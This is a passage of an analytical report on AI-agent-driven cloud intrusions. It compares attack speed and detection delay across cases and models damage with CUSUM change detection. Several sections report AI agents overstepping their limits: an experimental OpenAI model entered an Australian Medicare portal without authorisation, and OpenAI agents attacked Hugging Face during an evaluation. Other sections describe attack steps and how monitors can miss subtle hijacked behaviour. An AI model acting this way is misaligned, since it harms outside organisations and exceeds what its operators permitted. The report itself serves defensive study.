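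The second service principal was far busier. Clubic's *Cette attaque pilotée par IA a ravagé un environnement Azure* reports that it attempted more than 150 destructive or credential-related operations in 35 minutes. It listed the virtual machines and resource groups in two of the victim's subscriptions in five seconds. The attacker then looked through web application settings, probably for more credentials, and requested the keys to a storage account that did not exist. The deletions began immediately after that request failed. Within seven minutes, the attacker made more than 100 attempts to delete storage accounts, roughly one every four seconds, and deleted most of the targeted accounts. The attacker also deleted a key vault and other resources, targeted backup and recovery systems, and collected storage access keys.

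The deletions took seven minutes, which was probably too fast for a human to intervene. But the mapping had gone on for many hours before them, so an alert on unusual discovery by an application account could have come in time.

Microsoft saw five tokens issued to the second identity. The attacker used four for deletions and the other to list storage and retrieve keys. Microsoft infers that the attack was automated from the timing, the division of tasks and the overlap in when the tokens were used. The inference is sound, but several copies of an ordinary script would leave a similar pattern, so the case for a language model depends partly on the group's history. Sysdig, a cloud security company, had earlier found code from the same group, then known as JADEPUFFER, that contained reasoning in natural language and could rank targets and adapt its retries. Microsoft calls the new attack "agentic-driven".

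How the attacker got the credentials is unknown, but an employee of the victim had once pasted one service principal's secret into a public GitHub issue. Someone later edited the message, but GitHub kept the original in the edit history. Microsoft could not confirm that the attacker found the secret there.

### Storm-0940 and ConnectWise

In October 2026, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0940 and considers aligned with the Chinese state attacked customers of ConnectWise, an American company that makes software for managing other firms' computers. Reports of this case have mixed up two separate activities, one that failed completely and one that partly succeeded.

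The failed attack was a password spray, in which an attacker tries likely passwords on many accounts. Between 10 and 14 October, the group's machines made more than 151,000 attempts to log in to 327 accounts at eight organisations, and all of them failed. Attempts peaked on 11 October at 2,900 a minute. Almost 98% of the activity hit account lockouts, according to Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack*.

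The partial success came from stolen credentials for ConnectWise's cloud applications. Customers had installed these applications in their own Microsoft tenants, for example to back up their data, and given them standing permissions. Anyone with an application's credential could sign in to a customer's tenant as the application, without any employee's password or second factor. Storm-0940's agents tried this at more than 2,250 tenants. In one burst, they made more than 200 sign-ins in under four minutes with four application credentials.

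Microsoft itself helped to confuse the application sign-ins with the password guessing. It wrote that the group tried to sign in to more than 2,250 tenants at 2,900 attempts a minute, a sentence quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Microsoft ties Storm-0940 and ARTEX AI to ConnectWise attack*. The tenant count refers to the application sign-ins, while 2,900 a minute was the peak rate of failed password guesses. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Warns That China-Linked Hackers Unleash AI-Powered Cyberattacks on US Supply Chains* notes that the body of Microsoft's report keeps the two figures separate. The burst of 200 averaged a little over 50 sign-ins a minute, which is about a fiftieth of the quoted rate but still far more than a person could manage by hand.

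Welingelichte Kringen and others have reported that the attackers could reach 2,250 customer environments, but this is not a count of breached organisations. The security firm Huntress had confirmed unauthorised sign-ins at 162 tenants by 16 October. A day later, it had found sign-in activity from the attackers' address at almost 1,000 tenants, and sign-ins had succeeded at more than 300 of them. The increase may be due as much to Huntress searching more of its records as to the attackers getting into more tenants. Microsoft says a successful sign-in doesn't necessarily mean that anyone viewed or took data.

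Some of the sign-ins led to further access. On 15 October, Huntress saw an application in one tenant add itself to the most powerful administrator role. The attackers also added new secrets that would not expire until 2028, so that their access could outlast the original credential. Microsoft reports several cases in which attackers gained privileged access less than three hours after initial targeting. Legal 500's *FBI Warns Of AI-Driven Cyberattacks Operating At “Machine Speed”* (2026) reports that the FBI gave the same figure for some ARTEX attacks in its 13 November alert. Both Microsoft and the FBI describe selected cases, and neither gives a median.

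ConnectWise identified suspicious activity on 15 October and discovered the unauthorised access to its application identities on 17 October, according to Infosecurity Magazine. ConnectWise took several services offline. Nobody has explained publicly how the attackers obtained the credentials, so the three-hour figure excludes any time they spent getting them.

Google reports that attackers in a campaign that overlaps with Storm-0940's activity usually needed about four hours to get from the first compromised account to deep access to the victim's systems. The fastest case took 15 minutes. Both timings appear in *「人間とは明らかに違う」、15分でシステム深部に入り込むARTEX*, an article on the Japanese technology site @IT. The four-hour figure is one of the few published timings of an agent-run campaign that describe the usual case.

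### Barracuda

Barracuda's intrusion is the closest to a misuse of delegated access. The company had given an AI supplier a key to its cloud for a project and never revoked it when the project ended. In October 2026, someone hacked the supplier and could take the key. Barracuda's head of security, Arve Kjoelen, accepted that the forgotten key was the company's fault. The attacker used a copied credential and did not turn the supplier's software against Barracuda. Arghire (2026) identifies the attack as ARTEX-powered in *Barracuda Hacked Amid Surge in Artex-Powered Cyberattacks*.

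The attacker first used the key at 05:33 Dutch time on Sunday 1 November. Within a day he had moved from cloud accounts to a data analysis system, the company's source code and the servers that run its services. He used a series of systems and tokens to get there and compromised about ten cloud accounts in all.

Barracuda titled its account of the incident *Forty-four hours: Anatomy of a machine-speed intrusion*. The times it lists span just under 43 hours, which would put the last of them shortly after midnight on Tuesday 3 November. That span is how long the attacker was active, but some retellings make it sound like the time taken to detect the attack. *Agentic AI and Sustained Cyberattacks*, for example, refers to "44 hours before detection".

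Nobody at Barracuda noticed anything until 4 November, when an employee saw something odd. The attack was already over, so detection did not limit what the attacker did. If that date is also in Dutch time, between 66 and 90 hours had passed since the key was first used, and the attacker had been finished for almost a day or longer.

TecnoAndroid's *ARTEX attacca in meno di 3 ore* reports that Barracuda then discovered its logs recorded too little to determine which credentials he had read. It assumed he had read them all and replaced every affected credential.

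### The timings side by side

| Case | Clock starts | Clock stops | Elapsed time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's GitHub case | Agent begins searching GitHub | Agent begins taking data from Key Vault | 5 minutes |
| The same case, one correction | Requests to the vault fail | Corrected requests succeed | About 28 seconds |
| Storm-3168, mapping | First identity's discovery begins | That discovery ends | About 15.5 hours |
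| Storm-3168, destruction | Main series of deletions begins | That series ends | About 7 minutes |
| Storm-0940 | Initial targeting | Privileged access | Under 3 hours in several instances |
| Google's overlapping campaign | First account compromised | Deep access to systems | Usually about 4 hours; fastest 15 minutes |
| Barracuda, activity | First use of the forgotten key | Last listed action | Just under 43 hours |
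| Barracuda, detection | First use of the forgotten key | An employee notices | About 66 to 90 hours |

The rows measure different things, so they can't be ranked. Five minutes was enough to reach one vault with a secret that already had permission to open it, while the attacker in Barracuda's case spent nearly two days working through a whole company. If Barracuda had measured only the time until data was first taken, its figure might have been much closer to Microsoft's. For a defender, the time to first harm matters most when a single secret is worth stealing by itself, and the length of the activity matters more when the damage accumulates.

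### What makes these attacks fast

Much of the time in an ordinary intrusion passes between commands, while a person reads output, thinks, looks things up, writes the next command or sleeps. Agents shorten or remove most of these gaps.

When an agent's request fails, the error message goes back into the model's input, and the next attempt can follow in seconds. In an intrusion that Google examined, an attacker with access to a database was trying to take control of the server it ran on. After each error, the agents rebuilt their scripts and tried a different way of running them, leaving 240 log entries. An experienced human would make similar corrections but would have to be at the keyboard for each one.

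Several workers can pursue different possibilities at once, as the overlapping tokens in the Storm-3168 case suggest. The gain is limited because steps that depend on an earlier result still have to wait for it. ARTEX's planner, for example, holds back a task until the steps before it have succeeded. In the database intrusion, Google also found errors suggesting that agents working towards the same goal were overwriting one another's changes.

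The attacks continue through nights and weekends. The intruder in the Barracuda case started early on a Sunday, and Storm-0940's password guessing peaked on a Sunday. Human attackers also choose these hours because fewer defenders are at work, but agents can continue into Monday without anyone taking over.

Automatic use of each new secret probably matters most for delegated credentials. In ARTEX, a credential that one worker finds can become the starting point for another worker's next task without anyone reviewing what was stolen and deciding what to try. Barracuda's attacker went step by step in this way from one forgotten key to about ten accounts. Biometric Update mentions a Google investigation of a multi-agent framework that, once inside cloud infrastructure, automatically scanned for vulnerabilities and harvested credentials. Amazon, which runs decoy servers that imitate AI services,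 captured records of an ARTEX campaign that used stolen keys to access AI models and search for more keys.

The time between individual operations has little to do with a model's decisions. Google recorded 27 operations in 23 seconds as agents examined what an account could do in Amazon's cloud. In Microsoft's cloud, agents wrote a test file to storage and deleted it within 330 to 400 milliseconds. That is probably too little time to consult a large model between the two actions, so the agents had presumably prepared both in one script.

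### What slowed or stopped them

The agents often failed. Most of Storm-0940's targeting did not succeed, and lockouts stopped its password guessing at any speed, because a locked account rejects every further guess. Google found that some cloud operations failed because the stolen account lacked the necessary permission, and that security software on other machines blocked attempts to spread to them.

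Storm-3168 failed to delete the victim's SQL databases because it specified an unsupported API version. The agent in Microsoft's GitHub case corrected the same kind of mistake in 28 seconds, so the ability to recover from errors seems to vary between attacks, or even within one. Some of the other data survived because of resource locks, which prevent deletion even if the account's role allows it, and deletion protection on storage.

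Multifactor authentication helped only against attackers who got in through people's accounts. Its absence was one of the weaknesses in the attacks on South Korean banks, where intruders using ARTEX took the personal data of about 67,000 people. It would not have helped against Storm-3168 or the ConnectWise sign-ins, because an application that signs in with a valid secret is not prompted for a second factor.

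Attackers who are blocked at one point may just move to another. Barracuda's *The SOC case files* (2025) describes an ordinary ransomware attack on a manufacturer. The attackers got in through an account that the manufacturer had created for an outside vendor and never closed. At 1:17 a.m. they tried to spread through the network and disable its security software, but Barracuda's monitoring service blocked both attempts. They then moved to a server that the service did not cover, gained higher privileges there and launched their ransomware at 2:54, 97 minutes after the blocked attempts. By 2:59 the service had neutralised the affected devices that it did cover. Barracuda is describing its own product.

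ARTEX sends bursts of varied requests from one source, which can set off alarms. Google and the FBI both regard this noisiness as a weakness. Google also warns that an alarm doesn't stop an attack if someone still has to read it and decide how to respond.

### How much of the speed is due to AI

The manufacturer's attackers went from open attack to encryption in 97 minutes without AI agents. The fastest ransomware attack that Barracuda recorded in 2025 took three hours from break-in to encryption, according to Techzine's *Cyberaanvallers verbergen zich via misbruik van firewalls*. The FBI now presents an interval of about the same length as a sign of machine speed, but that interval ends at an earlier stage of the attack.

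CrowdStrike measures breakout time, the interval between an intruder's first access to one machine and his first move to another. Its 2026 threat report puts the average for criminal intrusions in 2025 at 29 minutes, down from 48 the year before, and the fastest at 27 seconds. These intrusions took place before ARTEX existed, so breaking out within minutes did not begin with autonomous agents. Criminals were already using language models in 2025, however, so the figures don't show how fast intruders were without AI. Breakout time also differs from what Google's four hours measures, since a first move to a neighbouring machine can fall well short of deep access.

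A group that Microsoft calls Storm-2949 offers a closer comparison, because it attacked the same cloud services as the agents did. In a campaign that Microsoft (2026) described in May, the attackers telephoned employees, pretended to be from the IT department and persuaded them to approve a sign-in prompt. This let the attackers reset the employees' passwords and lock them out. They then used Python scripts to list the organisation's users and applications and pick out the powerful ones. In one instance they downloaded thousands of files from OneDrive, Microsoft's file store, in a single action through its normal web page (TechRadar, *Microsoft warns hackers are exploiting password resets*), and an agent could not have done this much faster.

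The campaign as a whole was slower, and @IT's *攻撃者はEntra IDから本番Azureへどう到達した？* (2026) follows it over several days. The attackers' main target was a web application, but their first attempt to enter it directly failed. They searched related services, then found that one of the hijacked users owned a key vault. They changed the vault's access settings, took its secrets and used them to get into the application. They also added firewall rules to a database to let themselves in, copied the data and then deleted those rules.

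Both this campaign and the five-minute case involved secrets taken from a key vault, but their starting points were too different to show that AI accounts for the difference between days and minutes. Storm-2949 had to deceive people by telephone and reach an account with the right permissions, while the agent in the five-minute case came across a secret that could already open a vault. A fair test would time a skilled person with scripts and an agent, each starting with the same credential in identical environments. Incident reports can't substitute for that test, particularly when companies have an incentive to publish their most startling cases.

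It is hard to tell which parts of the ConnectWise attack involved a model. Microsoft attributes the campaign to AI agents running ARTEX, but Huntress observed that the attackers went through the tenants in sorted order, a few seconds apart, and thought this indicated "a script working from a target list". Both may be right, since an agent can write such a script and leave it to run. In that case, the model saved the attackers some preparation, but the sign-ins would have been just as fast if a person had written the script.

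Scripts were therefore enough to make individual steps fast, and well-organised criminals could already complete a whole attack within hours. Most plausibly, agents add the ability to connect the steps without a skilled person present. The 28-second correction is a small example, and the FBI says attackers with little technical knowledge now run several ARTEX intrusions at once. If so, the main change may be in how many victims face an attack at a speed that previously required an expert's full attention, rather than in the fastest times.

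## How long misuse goes unnoticed

The time to detect is the time from the first harmful action until the defender recognises it. For AI agents, the most widely repeated estimate is 14 hours, which comes from a survey in which security staff guessed how long they would need. Few real incidents have published dates, and in those that do, the victim took between a few days and almost three months to notice.

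### Where the 14 hours come from

Organisations estimate that it would take them 14 hours on average to detect a compromised agent, and another six days to contain the incident and repair the damage, according to *The 2026 State of AI Agent Identity Security Report* (Akeyless, 2026). Akeyless, which sells software that stores and issues credentials, commissioned the market research agency MRA Research to survey 400 IT and security staff in January and February 2026. The respondents worked for organisations with more than 500 employees in the United States and the United Kingdom, with a focus on finance and retail.

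| Expected time to detect a compromised agent | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Our controls would prevent it | 7% |
| Immediately | 13% |
| Within minutes | 19% |
| Within hours | 38% |
| Within a day | 16% |
| Within a week | 6% |
| Within two weeks | 2% |
| More than two weeks | 0% |
| We would likely not detect it | 0% |

The shares add up to 101% because of rounding. More than three-quarters of respondents expected to prevent the compromise or detect it within hours, and a few long estimates pull the average up. If "within hours" means about six hours, "within a day" 18 hours, "within a week" four days and "within two weeks" ten and a half days, the average among those who expected to detect the compromise is about 17 hours, close to the published figure. Two-thirds of that average comes from the 8% who answered "within a week" or "within two weeks". If four more of the 400 had answered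 "within two weeks" instead of "within hours", the average would have risen by about two and a half hours.

Almost no respondents expected a compromise to last more than two weeks or to go undetected. That confidence is hard to reconcile with the same survey's finding that only 44% said they knew where all their agents' credentials were. A firm that has lost track of a key is unlikely to be monitoring its use. The phrase "compromised AI agent" also covers both an agent that follows malicious instructions and one whose key a thief has copied, although the two leave different signs.

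Akeyless weakened and then dropped the hedge when it publicised the survey. Akeyless' *New Research Shows AI Agents Are Outpacing Identity Security*, a blog post, still presents the 14 hours as organisations' estimate but changes "would take" to "takes". An industry group republished the post almost word for word as Identity Defined Security Alliance's *New Research Shows AI Agents Are Outpacing Identity Security*. The press release, Akeyless' *Two-Thirds of Enterprises Suspect AI Agents Have Already Accessed Unauthorized Data* (2026), states without qualification that "It takes an average of 14 hours". Akeyless' *Frequently Asked Questions* later calls the figure "an average detection time", as though real cases had been timed. In a webinar, Akeyless' *What the data reveals about AI agent identity risk*, however, MRA's research director still described the 14 hours as what organisations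 estimate it would take.

### The five-hour figure

Another survey gives a shorter time. In Cloud Security Alliance's *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026), 58% of organisations said that detection and response take five hours or longer. The alliance, a not-for-profit group that promotes good practice in cloud security, surveyed 445 IT and security professionals online in September and November 2025, according to its press release, *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026). Zenity, which sells monitoring and control software for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. The alliance's own analysts interpreted the answers.

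The 58% is a share of organisations, not incidents, so a firm with one slow case counts as much as a firm with twenty. It also combines detection with response, so it would include a firm that spotted a problem in ten minutes and spent the rest of the day cleaning up. Only 47% of respondents reported an incident involving an agent in the past year, so if the 58% refers to the whole sample, some of those answers must be expectations.

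"Incident" is also a very broad category. Zenity's examples are a purchasing agent that was meant to research suppliers but sent one a request for a quote, and a support agent that began to change records it was only supposed to read. Neither case involved an attacker. In Cloud Security Alliance's *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026), a survey announced five days after this one's press release, 65% of respondents reported agent-related incidents in the past year. The 18-percentage-point gap between two surveys from the same organisation suggests that the result depends a good deal on the question and on who answers it.

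The 14-hour and five-hour figures can't be meaningfully averaged because they measure different things. Akeyless's 14 hours is the mean time to detect a hypothetical compromise. The alliance's five hours is a threshold that 58% of organisations reached or exceeded, and it covers both detection and response. Adding Akeyless's six days of containment and repair to its 14 hours gives about 158 hours, which is compatible with the alliance's result but could not have been predicted from it.

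Respondents to the two surveys also differed in their confidence. In the Zenity-funded survey, only 16% were highly confident that they could detect threats specific to agents, and 44% had little or no confidence. Hardly any of Akeyless's respondents thought they would miss a compromised agent. Both sponsors sell remedies for slow detection, so they have reason to publish alarming numbers. A more basic problem is that neither survey measured how long detection took.

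### METR's stolen key

METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do, published an account of a theft from one of its own agents (METR, 2026). In March 2026, a METR researcher was running agents on a personal cloud server meant to be reachable only through a Google sign-in. The researcher had relied on an AI model to write the app, and a flaw in the app silently switched off the sign-in. For several days, anyone on the internet could use the agents.

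An attacker found the server and prompted an agent to reveal the key to METR's account with a model provider. He also set up a way to log in again. Over three weeks he used the key to run publicly available models, spending about $600,000 in credits that the provider had given METR for free. He prompted the agent directly, so this was not an indirect prompt injection, and the three weeks of misuse were an ordinary case of a stolen credential.

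METR gives several reasons why nobody noticed. Its own tests use so many tokens that heavy traffic and strange errors looked normal. Its usage dashboard did not show all staff the requests the provider had rejected for exceeding a rate limit. The credits were free, so no bill arrived, and METR had no way at the time to set a spending limit on such a key. A small firm with one invoice agent would probably have spotted the same spending much sooner, so the three-week delay is partly due to METR's unusual usage.

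METR eventually realised that the extra usage did not come from any evaluation, traced it to the server and replaced the credentials there. It then alerted the company that had supplied the credits. Because METR was both the victim and the agent's operator, victim and operator found out at the same time. The public learned of the theft on 31 August, about five months after it began. METR does not give the exact dates of first use and discovery, but if the delay was about three weeks, it falls in a range that almost none of Akeyless's respondents chose.

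In May, attackers who made heavy use of agents probed METR's public systems. METR learned of the campaign from an outside tip-off. An independent security researcher told METR about a flaw that could have exposed unpublished data, and METR found no sign that the attackers had discovered the flaw.

### The Medicare portal

The longest documented delay involves an agent that no attacker was directing. In June 2026, OpenAI asked an experimental internal model to find out how much the Australian government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in the state of Victoria. The model lacked some of the safeguards in OpenAI's public products. It was supposed to use published statistics, but it gained non-public access to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal belonging to the agency Services Australia, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian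 breaches* (2026). Nobody had given the agent a credential for the portal, so the case is evidence about agents that exceed their tasks, and only indirectly about delegated access.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* takes its dates from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government released in November. The agent entered the portal between about 4 and 5 a.m. Australian Eastern Standard Time on 19 June (18 June in California). OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, 54 days later, and emailed Services Australia on 10 September, 29 days after that.

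The email went to an address for public tip-offs, and the agency's security staff saw it almost 36 hours later during a daily check. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline at 6 p.m. that day. The prime minister's office heard about it on 19 September. The public found out on 24 September, 97 days after the agent got in. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) was published the same day.

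Services Australia did not detect the Medicare breach, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would examine why government systems had missed it. OpenAI's routine monitoring missed it too. The company found the breach only when the July attack on Hugging Face prompted it to review its earlier training and evaluation activity, which spanned billions of runs.

The same review found activity on three other Australian government sites. At the Victorian Department of Health, agents had found an exposed access key and used it to query a reporting system, though OpenAI says it is unclear how much of the information was meant to be accessible. One search uncovered the activity on all four sites, so they are not four separate tests of how quickly OpenAI notices such activity.

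The extent of the breach also remained unclear after it was recognised. In its email of 10 September, OpenAI wrote that its review had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. A briefing for the responsible minister repeated this on 18 September and rated the incident as low impact. Ten days later, OpenAI apologised for its handling of the matter in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). According to IT-Online's account of that statement, the model had retrieved material including credentials and internal files. OpenAI still says it has found no evidence that the model reached anyone's medical records. But an agency that relied on the first notice would have seen no need to replace the credentials.

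### Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, from 11 to 13 July 2026 during an evaluation, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Again, no outside attacker was directing them. Hugging Face noticed the attack first and disclosed it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably carried it out. OpenAI then revealed its agents' role, which prompted the comments collected in Scimex's *OpenAI agent hacks startup by itself*.

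iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation who say that OpenAI did not notice until well after the threat was over and the FBI knew about it. The length of the delay depends on where the clock starts. OpenAI took nine days from the first day of the attack and seven from the last. An independent investigation by METR (2026) covered a period that began on 26 June, so as to include activity leading up to the attack, and counting from that date gives 24 days. METR's investigation does not explain why OpenAI was slow, because OpenAI's own investigation process was outside its scope.

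Hugging Face took at most five days to detect the attack, because it was publicly disclosed five days after it began. The first signals came from the company's own AI-assisted detection, according to an SC Media column by David Mytton, who runs the security company Arcjet. The agents had carried out more than 17,000 actions, most of which failed. This would have looked to Hugging Face like an agent-run intrusion, and the many failures probably made it easier to notice than a hijacked agent that takes a few permitted actions with a valid token.

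Hugging Face also used AI agents to rebuild the timeline of the attack from the attacker's log. This took hours and would have been impractical by hand. Safeguards on the first models the company tried blocked the material because they could not distinguish an investigator with real attack code from an attacker, so the company switched to a model it could run on its own machines.

| Case | Misuse began | Victim noticed | Agent's operator noticed | Public told |
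|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's key | March 2026 | About three weeks later | METR was also the operator | 31 August |
| Medicare portal | 19 June 2026 | 11 September, from OpenAI's email | By 12 August | 24 September |
| Hugging Face | 11 July 2026; earlier activity from 26 June | By 16 July | 20 July | 16 July for the attack; later for OpenAI's role |

The date an incident became public is a poor substitute for the date it was detected. Using it would make METR's detection time look like five months instead of three weeks, and would make OpenAI's detection time in the Hugging Face case look four days shorter than it was.

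### Kennedy's 14-minute attack

One company took much less time, about four and a half hours, to notice an attack. It was a customer of David Kennedy, a former hacker for the US National Security Agency, who described the attack in a CNN interview, according to International Business Times UK's *Living on Borrowed Time*. He said more than 30 types of agents had probed the company's systems at once. The attackers had valid usernames and passwords and found a flaw in how an application handled the second sign-in factor. They copied a large amount of data and encrypted the company's entire file system, all within 14 minutes.

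Nobody has independently verified this account, and Kennedy did not name the customer. If it is accurate, it describes an intrusion run by an agent using stolen passwords, not the hijacking of an agent. Staff did not detect the intrusion itself. People noticed an outage when the encrypted systems, which had kept running for a while, produced errors and restarted. Ransomware victims eventually find out because the attacker wants payment. A thief who only copied the data would have caused no outage, so even if the figure of four and a half hours were verified, it would be little guide to how long quiet theft goes unnoticed.

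### Why undetected misuse distorts the figures

Detection times can be recorded only for misuse that somebody notices. Suppose attackers hijack ten invoice-processing agents by email. Five of the owners notice, after 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 hours, and the other five never do. Anyone who averages the reported cases will get six hours, and without knowing about the five undetected cases, they cannot report that only half of the owners noticed within ten hours.

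If a later review uncovers one of those five after 60 days, the average for the six known cases rises to about 245 hours, or ten days. It rises because the firms looked harder, not because detection slowed. OpenAI's review raised the real average in the same way when it added a breach that was already 54 days old. A firm that never searches its old logs will therefore report shorter detection times than one that does.

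Records of recent incidents also cannot yet include long detection delays. For example, misuse that began in October 2026 could not have a recorded delay of six months by December. Many organisations have only recently given agents broad access, so the slowest discoveries may not have happened yet.

The surveys cannot fill this gap, because respondents can report only the incidents they know about. In the Cloud Security Alliance's April survey, 82% of enterprises had agents in their systems that they had not known about. In the alliance's *Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human Actions* (2026), 68% of organisations could not clearly tell their agents' actions from their people's. Such an organisation could see a suspicious action in its records and never count it as an agent incident.

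Published incidents could overstate the delay among detected cases. A theft that lasts for weeks makes news, as in ITPro's *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys*, while a firm that blocks a stolen key after ten minutes has little reason to announce it. Published incidents also leave out undetected cases, which include the longest delays, and this biases the record the other way. Nobody knows how large either effect is.

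Some known incidents also lack a public timeline. In a blog post, Akeyless describes a breach at the software company Vercel, where an employee had adopted an AI tool. Attackers compromised the tool's supplier and used a trusted OAuth token to get into internal systems. Akeyless does not report how long this misuse of delegated access took to detect.

None of the incidents with known dates involved an agent hijacked by hidden text. METR noticed unusual consumption, Kennedy's customer noticed an outage, and at Barracuda an employee saw something odd only after the attacker had finished. An invoice agent hijacked to forward messages about bank details would use few extra resources and break nothing. Its owner might first hear of the problem weeks later, from a supplier who has lost money, and might never connect the loss to the agent.

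A firm can avoid the bias from missing cases by staging harmless misuse of its own agents without warning the people who monitor them. It then knows when each test began and can count the tests nobody noticed. As with Li and colleagues' test of their monitor, the results would apply only to the kinds of misuse the testers thought to stage.

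## How detection delay turns into damage: a worked calculation

The harm a delay allows depends on how fast the misuse proceeds and how much the credential gives access to. The illustrative model below takes one rate from a real attack. Its other inputs are round numbers chosen to show which delays are worth shortening.

### Rate, time and ceiling

Let r be the number of harmful actions per minute, T_d the time to detect and T_c the time to contain. Let C be the number of harmful actions that would use up everything within the credential's reach. Then:

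harmful actions = the smaller of C and r × (T_d + T_c)

A minute of detection costs as much as a minute of containment, because the credential works during both.

The rate comes from the Storm-3168 intrusion, in which Biometric Update reports more than 100 deletion attempts in about seven minutes, or a little over 14 a minute. An agent carried out that intrusion, but it was not a hijacked agent. Other tasks go faster. At the pace of the ConnectWise attackers' burst of sign-ins, the uncapped figures would be about 3.5 times larger.

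| Time to detect plus time to contain | 14 actions a minute, unlimited targets | 14 actions a minute, 100 targets | One message a minute, mailbox of 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 71 | 71 | 5 |
| 1 hour | About 860 | 100 | 60 |
| 14 hours | 12,000 | 100 | 840 |
| 3 weeks | 432,000 | 100 | 20,000 |

The 14 hours is the survey respondents' guess at how long detection takes, and three weeks is roughly how long METR took to notice that its key had been stolen.

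Cutting the detection delay from 14 hours to one hour prevents more than 11,000 actions if the attacker never runs out of targets. If the only targets are 100 storage accounts, the same cut prevents none, because the attacker reaches the last account after seven minutes. The owner would have to stop the attack within those seven minutes to save any accounts, and stopping it after five would save 29.

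By contrast, an agent that steals slowly, at one message a minute, needs almost 14 days to forward all 20,000 messages in a mailbox. Within that period, detecting the theft an hour sooner protects another 60 messages.

A single intrusion can include both patterns. The Storm-2949 campaign lasted for days, but the attackers took dozens of secrets from the key vault in only four minutes, according to Microsoft, as quoted by NHIMG. An alarm on the first afternoon would have come too late to keep the secrets private, but replacing them then could still have protected much of the data.

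Because losses are capped at the number of targets, an average delay is a poor input to the formula. Suppose a firm with 100 targets stops half of its attacks after five minutes and the other half after almost 28 hours, an average of 14 hours. It loses 71 targets in each quick case and all 100 in each slow one, or about 86 on average, but the formula gives 100 for a 14-hour delay. The firm could also cut many hours from the slow cases, and so from its average delay, and still lose all 100 targets in each of them.

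The model also treats every action as equally harmful. One secret that opens a production system may do more damage than the next fifty secrets. If so, most of the damage happens at the start, and detection delay matters even less than the table indicates.

### Adding up evidence with CUSUM

Detection time depends partly on how much evidence a monitor requires before it raises an alarm. Statisticians study this problem as sequential change detection. Observations arrive one at a time, their distribution changes at an unknown moment, and a rule has to signal the change quickly without raising too many false alarms. The standard rule is CUSUM (cumulative sum), which E. S. Page introduced in *Continuous Inspection Schemes* (1954).

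CUSUM needs two probabilities for each action x: p(x), the probability that an agent takes that action in normal work, and q(x), the probability that a hijacked agent takes it. The log-likelihood ratio, ln(q(x)/p(x)), is positive if the action is more typical of a hijacked agent and negative if it is more typical of normal work. The monitor keeps a running total W, in the form that *Quickest Change Detection for Unnormalized Statistical Models* (2023) gives:

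W after this action = the larger of 0 and (W before it + ln(q(x)/p(x)))

The alarm sounds when W reaches a threshold h. W never falls below zero, so months of legitimate work can't build up a negative total that would delay the alarm after a hijacking.

Suppose 1% of the invoice agent's actions normally send mail to an address outside the firm's list of suppliers, and 22% do after a hijacking. Each outside message adds ln(0.22/0.01), or 3.09, to the total, and every other action subtracts 0.24. One legitimate message to a new supplier raises the total from zero to 3.09, and 13 ordinary actions bring it back to zero. With a threshold of 13.8, five outside messages in a row trigger the alarm.

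The average amount that a hijacked agent's actions add to the total is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D:

D = the sum over all actions of q(x) × ln(q(x)/p(x))

Here D is 0.22 × 3.09 − 0.78 × 0.24, or about 0.5. A larger D means hijacked behaviour looks less like normal work.

Ordinary actions pull the total down on average, so only an unlucky run of them can push it up to h. The probability of such a run shrinks roughly as e^(−h). If g is the average number of actions between false alarms, the threshold therefore has to be about ln(g). A hijacked agent adds D per action, which gives the approximation:

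delay in actions ≈ ln(g)/D

Gary Lorden proved in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution* (1971) that, as g becomes very large, no rule with the same limit on false alarms has a shorter worst-case average delay than CUSUM. Moustakides showed in 1986 that this holds for any g. *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2026) states both results, then examines where Lorden's formula fails.

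With one false alarm per million actions, ln(g) is 13.8. If D is 0.5, the alarm comes after about 28 actions, or two minutes at the Storm-3168 rate. If D is 0.01, it takes about 1,380 actions, or 97 minutes. In the invoice example, D falls to 0.01 if the hijacked agent sends outside mail in 2.7% of its actions instead of 22%.

These figures are rough. Ramtin and colleagues prove that a pair of more detailed formulas becomes exact as hijacked behaviour approaches normal behaviour. Assuming D is equal in both directions, those formulas give about 24 actions instead of 28, and about 820 instead of 1,380. The simple approximation therefore overstates the delay more when the hijacking is harder to see.

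CUSUM's delay is a number of actions, so the attacker's speed drops out of the detection part of the damage model:

harmful actions ≈ the smaller of C and ln(g)/D + r × T_c

An intruder who works twice as fast sets off the alarm in half the time, after the same number of actions, but he can still do more damage between the alarm and the moment the firm cuts off his access. In the example with 100 storage accounts and D at 0.5, the intruder deletes 28 before the alarm. If the firm then needs five minutes to cut off access, he deletes another 71, so the firm loses 99 accounts even though its statistical monitor worked almost perfectly.

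### False alarms in a large fleet

At a rate of one false alarm per million actions, an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day would cause a false alarm about once in 1,000 days. A company with 5,000 such agents and a separate running total for each would therefore have about five false alarms a day for its security team to handle.

| Average actions between false alarms (g) | False alarms in the fleet | Delay if D = 0.5 | Delay if D = 0.01 |
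|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 500 a day | 18 actions (1.3 minutes) | 921 actions (64 minutes) |
| 1 million | 5 a day | 28 actions (1.9 minutes) | 1,382 actions (97 minutes) |
| 100 million | 1 every 20 days | 37 actions (2.6 minutes) | 1,842 actions (129 minutes) |

Because the delay grows with the logarithm of g, the company can cut false alarms by a factor of 100, from five a day to one every 20 days, while making detection only a third slower. The extra delay is about 40 seconds if hijacked behaviour is distinctive and about 32 minutes if it is subtle.

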